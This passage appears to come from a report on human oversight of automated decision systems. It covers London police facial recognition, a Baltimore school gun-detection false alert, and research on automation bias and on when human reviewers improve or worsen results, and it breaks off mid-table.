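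Those figures don't show how unpleasant such a conversation can be. In February 2024, before the new policy, cameras near London Bridge mistook Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court wanted the brother for breaching bail after he allegedly caused Thompson grievous bodily harm. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that they had the right man, but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked his brother's police record. City AM reports that the stop lasted about 30 minutes.

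The officers had approval control and noticed that something was wrong, yet Thompson still had to prove the software had made a mistake. Doubt is useful only if officers are willing to end a stop because of it. The Met later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement.

### Half a million faces and one alert

British Transport Police, which polices the railways, got very different results in a pilot at London stations. By June 2026 it had scanned more than 330,000 faces and received no correct alerts and one false one, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. By the time the pilot ended in July, it had scanned more than 500,000 faces without another alert. The pilot cost more than £320,000 and took nearly 100 hours of police time, according to Biometric Update's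 *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

In a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, the Met used cameras fixed to lampposts to scan almost as many faces as the railway system had. The Croydon system also produced just one false alert, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, but the pilot led to 173 arrests. The two systems therefore wrongly flagged about the same share of passers-by. However, an alert in Croydon was almost certainly right, while the only alert on the railway was wrong.

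The difference comes from how many real matches there were to find. Suppose a system scans 500,000 faces and makes one false alert:

| Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 on average | 1 | 9% |

An officer who has learned to trust the alerts in Croydon could therefore be badly misled by them at a station, even with the same software and threshold. One alert is too few to place the railway pilot in this table, but it probably would not be near the top.

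On 15 April 2026 the Met scanned about 26,000 faces at King's Cross in five hours and got seven correct alerts, one false alert and seven arrests, so wanted people do go to railway stations. The railway force may have had a narrower watchlist, since British Transport Police (2026) describe the aim as finding people wanted for serious offences. It may also have used a stricter threshold, or the software may have missed people because of the cameras' position or the lighting. The force needs to know which of these explains its results, because a longer watchlist would not help if the cameras were badly placed. It has since extended the trial to the London Underground.

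### Watchlists, race and the size of the sample

A longer watchlist also produces more false matches. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the Met's software at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly flagged about 1 in 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000. It compares each face with everyone on the list, so a list ten times as long gave about ten times as many false matches.

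Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* (2026) reports a complaint by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, that nearly every watchlist is longer than the one before. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) adds that police have wrongly put children on watchlists. Officers can't correct that kind of mistake by comparing faces carefully, because the person in the street is the person in the photograph.

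Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged were Black. The force replied that this was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The Met says accuracy also did not differ significantly by race or gender in the laboratory's tests.

Ten cases are too few to measure the size of a disparity, but they may be enough to suggest one, depending on who walked past the cameras. Garbett found that more than half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with an above-average Black population, including Thornton Heath, where 40% of residents are Black. If 40% of the people scanned at every deployment were Black, and everyone scanned was equally likely to be wrongly flagged, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people would be about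 1%. If half of the people scanned were Black, it would be about 5%. Chance alone is therefore a weak explanation unless the crowds were mostly Black.

This doesn't show that the software is worse at recognising Black faces. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by could be confused with more of the people on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. The Met could investigate this by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists and estimating that of the crowds. The cause makes little difference to the person stopped by mistake. The policy also determines where the cameras go, so some communities could face more scanning and more mistaken stops even if the algorithm is fair.

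### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. They argued that it breached their rights to privacy, free expression and assembly because it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in a similar case, because that force's policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

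Carlo and Thompson's expert first estimated that the Met could place cameras in 85% of London, then reduced the figure to 62%. The Met put the hotspot areas where cameras could physically stand at 7.6%. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, did not need to settle the dispute, because a policy can cover a large area and still have clear rules. They found that the limits on purpose, watchlists and locations, and the proportionality requirement, were enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. They dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

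In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said the court had confirmed that the force was using the technology "responsibly and with care". The ruling was narrower. The judges said they were not concerned with the merits of facial recognition, and Thompson and Carlo had not asked them to decide whether its use was proportionate. The judges heard only a thin argument about race and did not test how well officers compare the images, which is the part of the policy that protects someone wrongly flagged.

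Rowley stressed that trained officers review every alert. But an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the Met does not refresh this training or officially record completion rates, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. Without those records, the force can't easily show that officers at a deployment have up-to-date training.

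Critics also object that Parliament has never passed a law specifically on live facial recognition. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, has called the existing rules a "patchwork". The government has announced plans for such a law and for an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

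### One officer or two

The European Union's AI Act has a stricter rule for checking matches. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification by a high-risk remote biometric system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Met's policy, as the judges describe it, calls for trained officers to assess an alert but not for two separate confirmations. British Transport Police describe a single officer comparing the camera image with the person.

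The EU rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where requiring two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state could therefore let its police rely on one officer's check. However, the Act bans most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people and for suspects in serious crimes.

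A second check would prevent some mistaken stops but would also let some wanted people go. Suppose one officer accepts six out of ten false matches, as may have happened at the Met, and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones, an invented figure. If two officers worked independently and both had to agree, they would accept 3.6 of the ten false matches on average, so two or three fewer innocent people would be stopped for a short conversation. They would also reject about 200 of the Met's 2,067 correct alerts, letting about 100 more people on the watchlist go than one officer would.

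In practice, the benefit could be even smaller, because two officers comparing the same photographs tend to make the same mistakes. Both might have mistaken Thompson for his brother. Risking some correct alerts to catch false ones looks much more worthwhile where real matches are rare. The railway pilot produced no correct alerts to lose, and a second officer might have caught the only false one.

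## A school gun-detection alert that people cancelled and police still answered

In Baltimore County, Maryland, school staff check gun alerts from cameras, but police elsewhere respond to them. On 20 October 2025 the staff correctly cancelled an alert about a teenager holding a bag of Doritos, but seventeen minutes later police arrived and drew their guns on him. In London, the officers who check a facial-recognition match also decide whether to approach the person, so a match they reject goes no further.

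### From the camera to the police

The software, Gun Detect, comes from Omnilert, a company in Virginia. It searches images from a school's existing security cameras for people and for nearby objects that look like firearms. In a press release about another Maryland district, Omnilert says the software also recognises "physical behavior consistent with gun violence", so how somebody holds an object can matter as well as its shape. It does not use facial recognition.

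Baltimore County introduced the software in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by the following spring (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The three-year contract is worth $2.6 million, The Baltimore Banner reports.

Two groups of people check what the software finds, starting with Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who Omnilert says can verify a gun in as little as three seconds. The company advertises that its system can then dispatch police, lock doors and sound alarms within another two seconds.

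According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety provide a second check on each alert before anyone calls the police. If they validate the alert, the department notifies the police. If they cancel it, nobody is supposed to do anything more. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

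On paper, then, the safety department has approval control over the police response.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after football practice. According to a lawsuit the four later filed, the software put the probability that he had a gun at 90%. Most details of what followed come from the district's timeline, and the dispatch time comes from the lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

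| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's monitoring staff forwarded the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Three reviewers looked at it and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:21 | Police sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

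One of the three reviewers worked for the police department, so at least one person in the department knew by 7:06 that there was no gun. The officers who arrived were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", but they found no gun. According to the lawsuit, they ordered all four teenagers to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

The police department said its officers had "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". But that information was wrong. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the lawsuit alleges that the officers had the picture of Allen with the crisps and failed to review it before drawing their guns.

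The principal may have been less certain than the officers that the object was a weapon. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, reports her writing that it "might not" be one. If so, people left out her doubt as they passed the message on, although nobody had learned anything new about the object.

The district's review improved on Omnilert's. If the county had let Omnilert's monitoring staff call the police directly, officers would have set out at about 7:04. The district's reviewers saw the mistake within two minutes, but their decision to cancel the alert did not stop the police from coming.

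### Why the principal missed the cancellation

Three days after the incident, the district's superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do". GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reports that she rejected the idea of a comprehensive evaluation. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and published its findings in November 2025.

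Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone screen could cause someone to miss the text message announcing a cancellation. The principal said she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

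Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and her report, so enlarging the image cannot explain the whole delay. The lawsuit alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. If so, the cancellation was already on her phone, and a video link that showed the word "cancelled" when she opened it would have been more useful than a separate message.

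Training was another weakness. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but the investigators could not confirm this because the district provided no attendance logs. They found that it had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training.

Even the district's spokesperson was unsure of the rule. The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips* reports that she first said the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then said that administrators are expected to work directly with the central security office. It is unsurprising that a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun also got the rule wrong.

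But the misunderstanding could lead to an armed response only because the cancellation merely told people that the alert was over. Anyone who had received the picture could still call the police. According to WMAR-2 News, the inspector general also found that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, asks why none of the ten police recipients told the responding officers what the reviewers had found.

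### Making a cancellation hold

The inspector general recommended that the district:

- review how many people receive alerts
- have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and police on the alert procedure twice a year.

The district said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that month. It had earlier told administrators with concerns about an alert to contact one of two senior officials directly. In November 2026 the district was still using Omnilert in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

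Reducing the number of recipients may help more than training. Engel says the county gets 12 false alerts a day, which would be about 8,800 in two years. If each one reached 12 people besides the three reviewers, those people had more than 100,000 chances to act on a cancelled alert. Even if they made that mistake only once in 100,000 times, they would probably have made it about once. Training can hardly make people more reliable than that, but sending each alert to three extra people instead of 12 would remove three-quarters of the chances for a mistake.

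These measures would not stop a principal who missed a cancellation from calling the police. In *Omnilert*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which helps represent the students, proposes stricter controls. The dispatch system would log cancellations automatically. Dispatchers would have to check an alert's status before sending officers and tell them that the call began with an AI alert. Nobody could override a cancellation unless the designated reviewers agreed.

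Stricter controls also carry a risk, because reviewers could cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal who sees a gun or hears shots should therefore be able to call the police at once, whatever the reviewers have decided. A principal who has only the picture the reviewers have already examined has no new evidence and could check with them first, which should take a minute or two. Checking works only if somebody answers, and the Kenwood principal said she had tried to contact safety staff.

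Omnilert's position has also changed. In 2025 it said its involvement ended when the alert was marked as resolved and that "the system operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. After the students sued in November 2026, the company apologised to them and said "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Under the 2025 arrangement, whether an alert stayed cancelled depended on each person who had received it.

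The lawsuit names Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. It seeks damages and a court order barring the schools from using the software until they have adequate procedures for verifying and cancelling alerts. The court has not ruled on the allegations. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes one allegation, that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This is overstated, since the county had a protocol and its reviewers caught the error. The students have a much stronger case about what happened after 7:06.

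### What set off the alert

Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. Its spokesperson said most people would think it looked like a gun, even if they knew it was not one. Allen, who says the police showed him the image, disagreed: "It looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert has declined to publish the image, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders can't judge.

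According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general's investigators found that the software had reacted to the movement, position and angle of Allen's hand, and had not detected "a single blue potato chip bag as a threat". He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed.

The two explanations largely overlap, since both include how Allen held the bag. The difference matters mainly for preventing future false alerts. If the bag's colour and shine were the main cause, Omnilert could train the software on more pictures of shiny packaging. But a phone or keys held at the same angle could also trigger an alert if the main cause was how Allen held the bag.

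Neither explanation shows why Omnilert's monitoring staff passed the image on when the district's reviewers rejected it. The monitoring staff may have looked for only a few seconds, and automation bias may have made them more likely to see a gun. They also had good reason to forward doubtful cases, because Omnilert considers missing a real gun the worst outcome and knew the district would look again.

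The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes a moving object and does not use a person's race or gender. But Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes the software is more likely to raise a false alert about a Black person, and he questions whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white.

Davis has no figures for the first claim, but the inspector general's reason does not rule it out. Software that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with darker skin, for example by failing more often to distinguish a darker hand from a dark object in poor light. Omnilert could test this by filming people with different skin tones holding the same objects in the same places. Davis's second objection is about the principal's judgement, which a finding about the software can't address.

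### What "fewer than 1%" means

According to the inspector general's figures, as Matthews reports them, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required it to notify the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, that gives:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| The software flags an object | 10,000 |
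| Omnilert's monitoring staff forward an alert | 400 |
| The district needs to notify the police | Fewer than 4 |

People therefore do nearly all the sorting of possible threats from harmless objects. The 90% score for Allen's bag also does not appear to have been a true probability. If it were, and if such scores are typical of the alerts that reach the district, far more than 1% of those alerts would need the police.

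An alert can be reasonable even if it doesn't need a police response. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the share of outright mistakes must be lower than the share that did not need police, though nobody has published a figure for outright mistakes. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* nevertheless reports the inspector general's finding as 99% false positives, and the lawsuit makes a similar claim.

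An alert that leads to a police response doesn't necessarily involve a gun, either. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, officers searched Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County, because of an Omnilert alert. They found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. Fewer than 1% of alerts can still be a lot of police responses. At Engel's 12 alerts a day, 1% would be about 88 in two years, or nearly one a week. The number of alerts that need a police response can also differ from the number that get one, since police came to Kenwood even though that alert did not require them.

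The 1% figure also doesn't measure how well the reviewers recognise a real gun, since someone who cancelled every alert without looking at it would be right at least 99% of the time. The district could check this by planting images of a real gun from a staged test among the alerts, as a company can plant test cases for its phishing reviewers. The police would need to know about the test, and the district would need to ensure that no test alert could reach them.

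The figures do not include guns that the software never flags. Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, also used Omnilert when a student shot and killed a classmate there in January 2025. The software did not detect the handgun, so there was no alert for a reviewer to validate. Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible to the cameras, according to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*. An injured student has sued the company.

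## What the eight systems have in common and where they differ

School safety staff in Baltimore County had to approve a gun alert before anyone was supposed to call the police, while Microsoft's Defender can disconnect a laptop from the network without human approval. The table compares all eight systems. "Time available" is roughly how long a decision can wait before it loses most of its value.

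| System | What the machine does alone | Control people keep | Time available | Can the action be undone? | Who bears an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud scoring | Scores each payment, then approves or declines it | Settings; correction through refunds | Seconds | A refund reverses a fraud, but a declined purchase may be lost | Merchants, banks and cardholders |
| Money-laundering alerts | Selects and ranks accounts; some products can also close alerts | Approval of reports; settings where alerts close unread | Days | Staff can reopen a closed alert if they suspect a mistake | The public, or a customer wrongly suspected |
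| Sepsis alerts | Scores patients and alerts staff | Approval of all treatment | Hours | Staff can stop a treatment but can't recover lost time | The patient |
| Heart monitors | Labels beats and selects episodes | Approval by a technician and a physician | Usually days, but minutes for the worst rhythms | A doctor can revise a diagnosis, but only if somebody saw the episode | The patient |
| Insulin pumps | Measures glucose and doses between meals | Settings; approval of meal doses in hybrid systems | Minutes | No, the wearer can only eat sugar | The wearer |
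| Network defence | Detects intrusions; can isolate machines and disable accounts | Settings and correction | Seconds to minutes | Staff can reconnect a machine, but often can't undo an attack | The user cut off, or the whole organisation |
| Live facial recognition | Compares faces with a watchlist and alerts officers | Approval of each approach; settings for the scanning | Seconds | Officers can end a stop but can't undo it | The person stopped, or the public if a wanted person walks on |
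| School gun detection | Flags objects in camera images | Approval of the police response | Seconds to minutes | Reviewers can cancel an alert, but nobody can undo an armed stop | Students and staff |

In all eight systems the software senses and scores by itself, and they differ mainly in who decides and acts afterwards. They also differ in who suffers from mistakes, as the last column shows. The wearer of an insulin pump both controls the machine and suffers from its mistakes, while most other reviewers' mistakes harm somebody else. This gives the wearer a reason to pay attention that no procedure can give an analyst, but it isn't always enough, since some young pump users skip most of their meal doses.

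### Why people keep control where they do

Speed is a good explanation for why three of the systems act without human approval. Nobody could read 3,500 card payments a second, a network intruder can reach another machine in under a minute, and an insulin pump that needed approval for every dose would have to wake its wearer throughout the night.

The number of cases seems to matter more than speed in determining whether a person must approve a system's decision. Facial recognition and gun detection procedures still require a person's agreement, even though that person may have only seconds to decide. The Met's cameras produced about ten alerts per deployment, and Baltimore County's schools get about 12 false alerts a day, according to the students' lawyer, so a person can be available to check each one. In money laundering, US banks have 30 days to file a report, yet some software can now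 close an alert within seconds because there are far more alerts than analysts have time to read.

Reversibility only partly explains where people keep control. People approve the armed police response, which can't be undone, and leave the reversible step of isolating a laptop to software. The insulin pump fits this pattern worst, because it doses without approval and nobody can take a dose back out of the body, though small, frequent doses limit the harm. Reversibility also helps only if somebody notices the mistake, which is unlikely when a security alert is wrongly closed.

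Legal responsibility helps explain why a person decides at a British bank, where the nominated officer must personally judge whether a colleague's suspicion is well founded. It explains card payments poorly, because banks must answer for fraud and yet no employee decides on a payment. Institutions often add a reviewer before any law requires one. US banks have had analysts read money-laundering alerts although the law doesn't require a person to read each one. The Met's officers check matches under the force's own policy, and two sets of reviewers checked the gun alerts in Baltimore County under company and district procedures.

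The amount of human control can also change while the speed, the reversibility and the law stay much the same. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an AI assistant called CyberAlly. Analysts checked its verdicts on phishing emails while they were learning to trust it. Later they let it act more independently and reversed the blocks it made by mistake.

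*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese small-business lender that instead restored human control. From 2021 to mid-2023, a model decided every loan without human involvement. The lender then gave the final decision back to loan officers because they could find out information that the model lacked. It made the change partly because regulators had capped its interest rates, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also wanted a broader range of customers, whose prospects were harder to judge from data.

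### What a person needs for control to be real

A reviewer needs five things before their judgement can reliably change what happens:

- Authority to refuse what the machine proposes, as the Met's officers have when an alert looks wrong.
- Time to judge each case, which an anti-money-laundering team lacks if its alerts pile up faster than it can read them.
- Information beyond the machine's score, such as what a nurse learns by examining a patient whom the sepsis software has flagged.
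- A way to make the decision take effect, which the reviewers in Baltimore County lacked when police answered an alert they had cancelled.
- Feedback on past decisions, which a bank rarely gets about the card payments it declined.

Having four of the five may not help much, since a well-informed reviewer with plenty of time achieves nothing if nobody acts on their answer. Even a reviewer with all five can judge only the cases they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, argues that oversight in general depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on their competence. If a clinic stopped using heart-monitor technicians, for example, its cardiologists would never see the recordings in which the model had found nothing.

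### What experiments show about human review

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse (g = −0.54).

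In one set of experiments, adding people to an AI system improved accuracy on one task and reduced it on another. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the machine. This judgment matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

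*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People and AI together again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and the AI handled separate parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

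Comparison with the better of staff or software alone is a demanding test. An organisation may not know in advance which would do better, and when the two are close, the one picked as better after the experiment may have led partly by luck. Results also vary widely around the averages, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular bank or hospital.

### Where reviewers improved the result

Lending offers some of the best evidence from real work. *The Power of Disagreement* reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications under four conditions, with limited or rich information and with or without the algorithm's reasons. Their joint decisions were better than those either made alone.

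Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the gain came from a few corrections, and that disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they noticed that the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. Showing them the reasons made their disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

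Reviewers can also pick up risks that a model misses. LendingClub, a US lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification by staff. *Second Opinions* finds that when these reviewers changed a borrower's interest rate, the change helped predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's prediction.

The Chinese lender's results are more mixed. Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 after meeting each borrower online for about half an hour. Average profit was 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the lender had followed the AI, but the officers reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

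The estimate assumes, among other things, that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms. Much of the gain came from lending more, since the officers' average credit limit was 27% higher than the AI's. The lender might have got part of that gain more cheaply by changing the model's settings.

### What a veto costs

A reviewer who can only accept or reject alerts can't find anything that the machine missed. The best they can do for sensitivity is to leave it unchanged:

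sensitivity after review = machine's sensitivity × share of correct alerts the reviewer accepts.

In a simulation of network defence in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), the software detected 98.4% of attacks, and the simulated analysts correctly identified about 90% of the real attacks they reviewed. When they reviewed every alert, detection fell to about 88.5% (98.4% × 90%), but the false-alarm rate was 0.7%, compared with 12.6% when they had time to review only about one alert in eight.

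A similar trade-off appears when real people compare faces. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of photographs that commercial software had matched. The volunteers did not see the software's verdicts. They accepted 8.5% of the false matches made at the software's loosest security setting and 21% of those made at its strictest, because the two faces in a false match that passes a strict threshold look more alike.

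Strict settings are much safer overall, although Edakoth and colleagues warn that they increase the risk where people check the results. Out of a million comparisons between different people, the software would produce about 1,000 false matches at the loosest setting and ten at the strictest. Reviewers with these error rates would let through about 85 of the 1,000 and two of the ten, so they would miss a larger share at the strictest setting but far fewer in total.

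More seriously, the volunteers also rejected a third of the correct matches. If police officers rejected the Met's 2024–25 alerts at the same rates, they would catch about eight of the ten false ones but let nearly 700 people on the watchlist go. Real officers would probably do better, since they have training and can look at the person. The volunteers also saw unusually difficult correct matches, and nine of their 12 pairs were false, which may have made them suspicious. Still, a reviewer who is usually right can do more harm than good when nearly all the alerts are correct.

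*Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate a person has to be at comparing faces to improve on a machine's results. The study used existing judgements of 84 pairs of faces by 73 people, from students to forensic examiners, and averaged each person's ratings with the machine's. The machine alone had an AUROC of 0.947. People who scored as low as about 0.855 could still improve the result, because they made different mistakes from the machine. For most people below that level, the combined result was worse than the machine's alone.

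Nobody had the final say in that study, so it shows whether people's judgements contain something useful, not whether they would use a veto well. It still suggests that a police force or border agency should test its reviewers individually before giving them a veto.

### When the machine's advice is wrong

In most of these face-matching tests, people judged the images without knowing the machine's result. Reviewers at work usually know it, so automation bias can affect them.

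Wrong suggestions that appear to come from AI can sharply reduce radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so expertise protected them only partly.

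Training in using AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025, researchers in Pakistan randomly assigned 44 physicians to receive either error-free advice from ChatGPT or advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those who received the flawed advice scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment (95% confidence interval, 8 to 20 points). Participants could ignore ChatGPT, but about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

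The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that physicians would be better off with none. Advice that is wrong half the time is also unusually bad. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, gives a better idea of the balance between benefit and harm. Participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those effects didn't depend on how often the AI was right, it would help on average above about 26% accuracy (4.8 ÷ 18.2). For students, who lost 9.6 points when it was wrong, the threshold would be about 42%.

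Automation bias weakens the case for relying on a person as a safeguard, because people make poorer judgements when the machine needs correcting. It does not necessarily make AI assistance a bad idea.

### Whether oversight becomes a formality

Some critics go further and argue that a reviewer can end up with little to do except take the blame. An organisation buys software that is usually right, adds a reviewer because customers or regulators expect one, and gives that person too many cases to judge properly, so the reviewer learns to agree with the software. When a bad decision comes to light, the organisation can blame the reviewer who approved it, even though the reviewer chose neither the threshold nor the workload. Agreeing is also safer for the reviewer, who can partly blame the software after approving its mistake but takes all the blame for wrongly overruling it.

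*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes much of this in the way companies sell AI agents. Developers tell users to check the output but give them few ways to do so, which leaves nearly all the oversight to the user. People who have to approve one step after another stop paying close attention. The paper says that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the more people rely on the agent, the more they lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes.

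A reviewer's presence can also reassure people without improving the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with customers of a large German savings bank. Bankers who had the final say over an AI's investment advice changed it, but its average quality stayed about the same. Customers still followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker was involved, especially for risky investments. A second experiment suggested that they did so mainly because of emotional trust. The customers gained from this because the advice was good, but the same trust in bad advice would have cost them money.

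Frequent disagreement with the machine doesn't prove that oversight works. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. They often rejected the advice, but they followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, in 55% of cases.

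The European Commission (2025) concluded from a study by its researchers that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. One likely reason is that discrimination may show up only when someone compares many decisions. A reviewer who sees one rejected applicant can't tell that the software rejects too many women.

Defenders of human review reply that these are faults of design and staffing that organisations can fix. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They want developers to build in pauses at important points and to help users catch up on what an agent has done. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and keep them in practice.

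Some design changes have worked in trials. In a follow-up to the study of the 44 physicians, 72 others received ChatGPT's advice with errors in half the cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, according to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. But the light could stay green if all the models made the same mistake.

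People can use an AI system daily without automatically approving its output. The university security analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues closed seven cases as harmless after their AI agent had classified them as malicious.

Staffing and incentives may matter even more than the screen. The Chinese lender showed its loan officers' progress on a large display to create peer pressure. Chen and colleagues found that officers who had fallen behind the others added less value, by about 0.7% of the amount lent, which is more than three times the officers' average contribution of 0.2%. Officers also added less at busy hours and around public holidays, when they were probably tired.

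In July 2024 the lender began judging officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, peer pressure and personal ties did less damage, and officers made better use of what they had learned from borrowers. But fatigue, which better incentives can't relieve, and distrust of the AI did more harm than before.

The defenders' reply is most convincing where cases are few and the reviewer can learn something that isn't in the machine's data, as a loan officer can in half an hour with a borrower. It is least convincing for card payments, where no training or screen design could make human review of individual payments more than a formality. The bank would do better to put the reviewer in charge of the thresholds and of checking declined payments, and could then fairly hold them responsible for the results.

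## Why supervised systems are the usual baseline for autonomous ones

An organisation that wants to remove a human reviewer has to show that the machine does well enough alone. The result depends on whether the organisation compares the machine with people working alone, people working with the machine, or a performance target fixed in advance.

Suppose a heart clinic has software that labels recordings and technicians who check the labels. The table gives invented figures for every 100 patients with a dangerous arrhythmia.

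| | Patients found |
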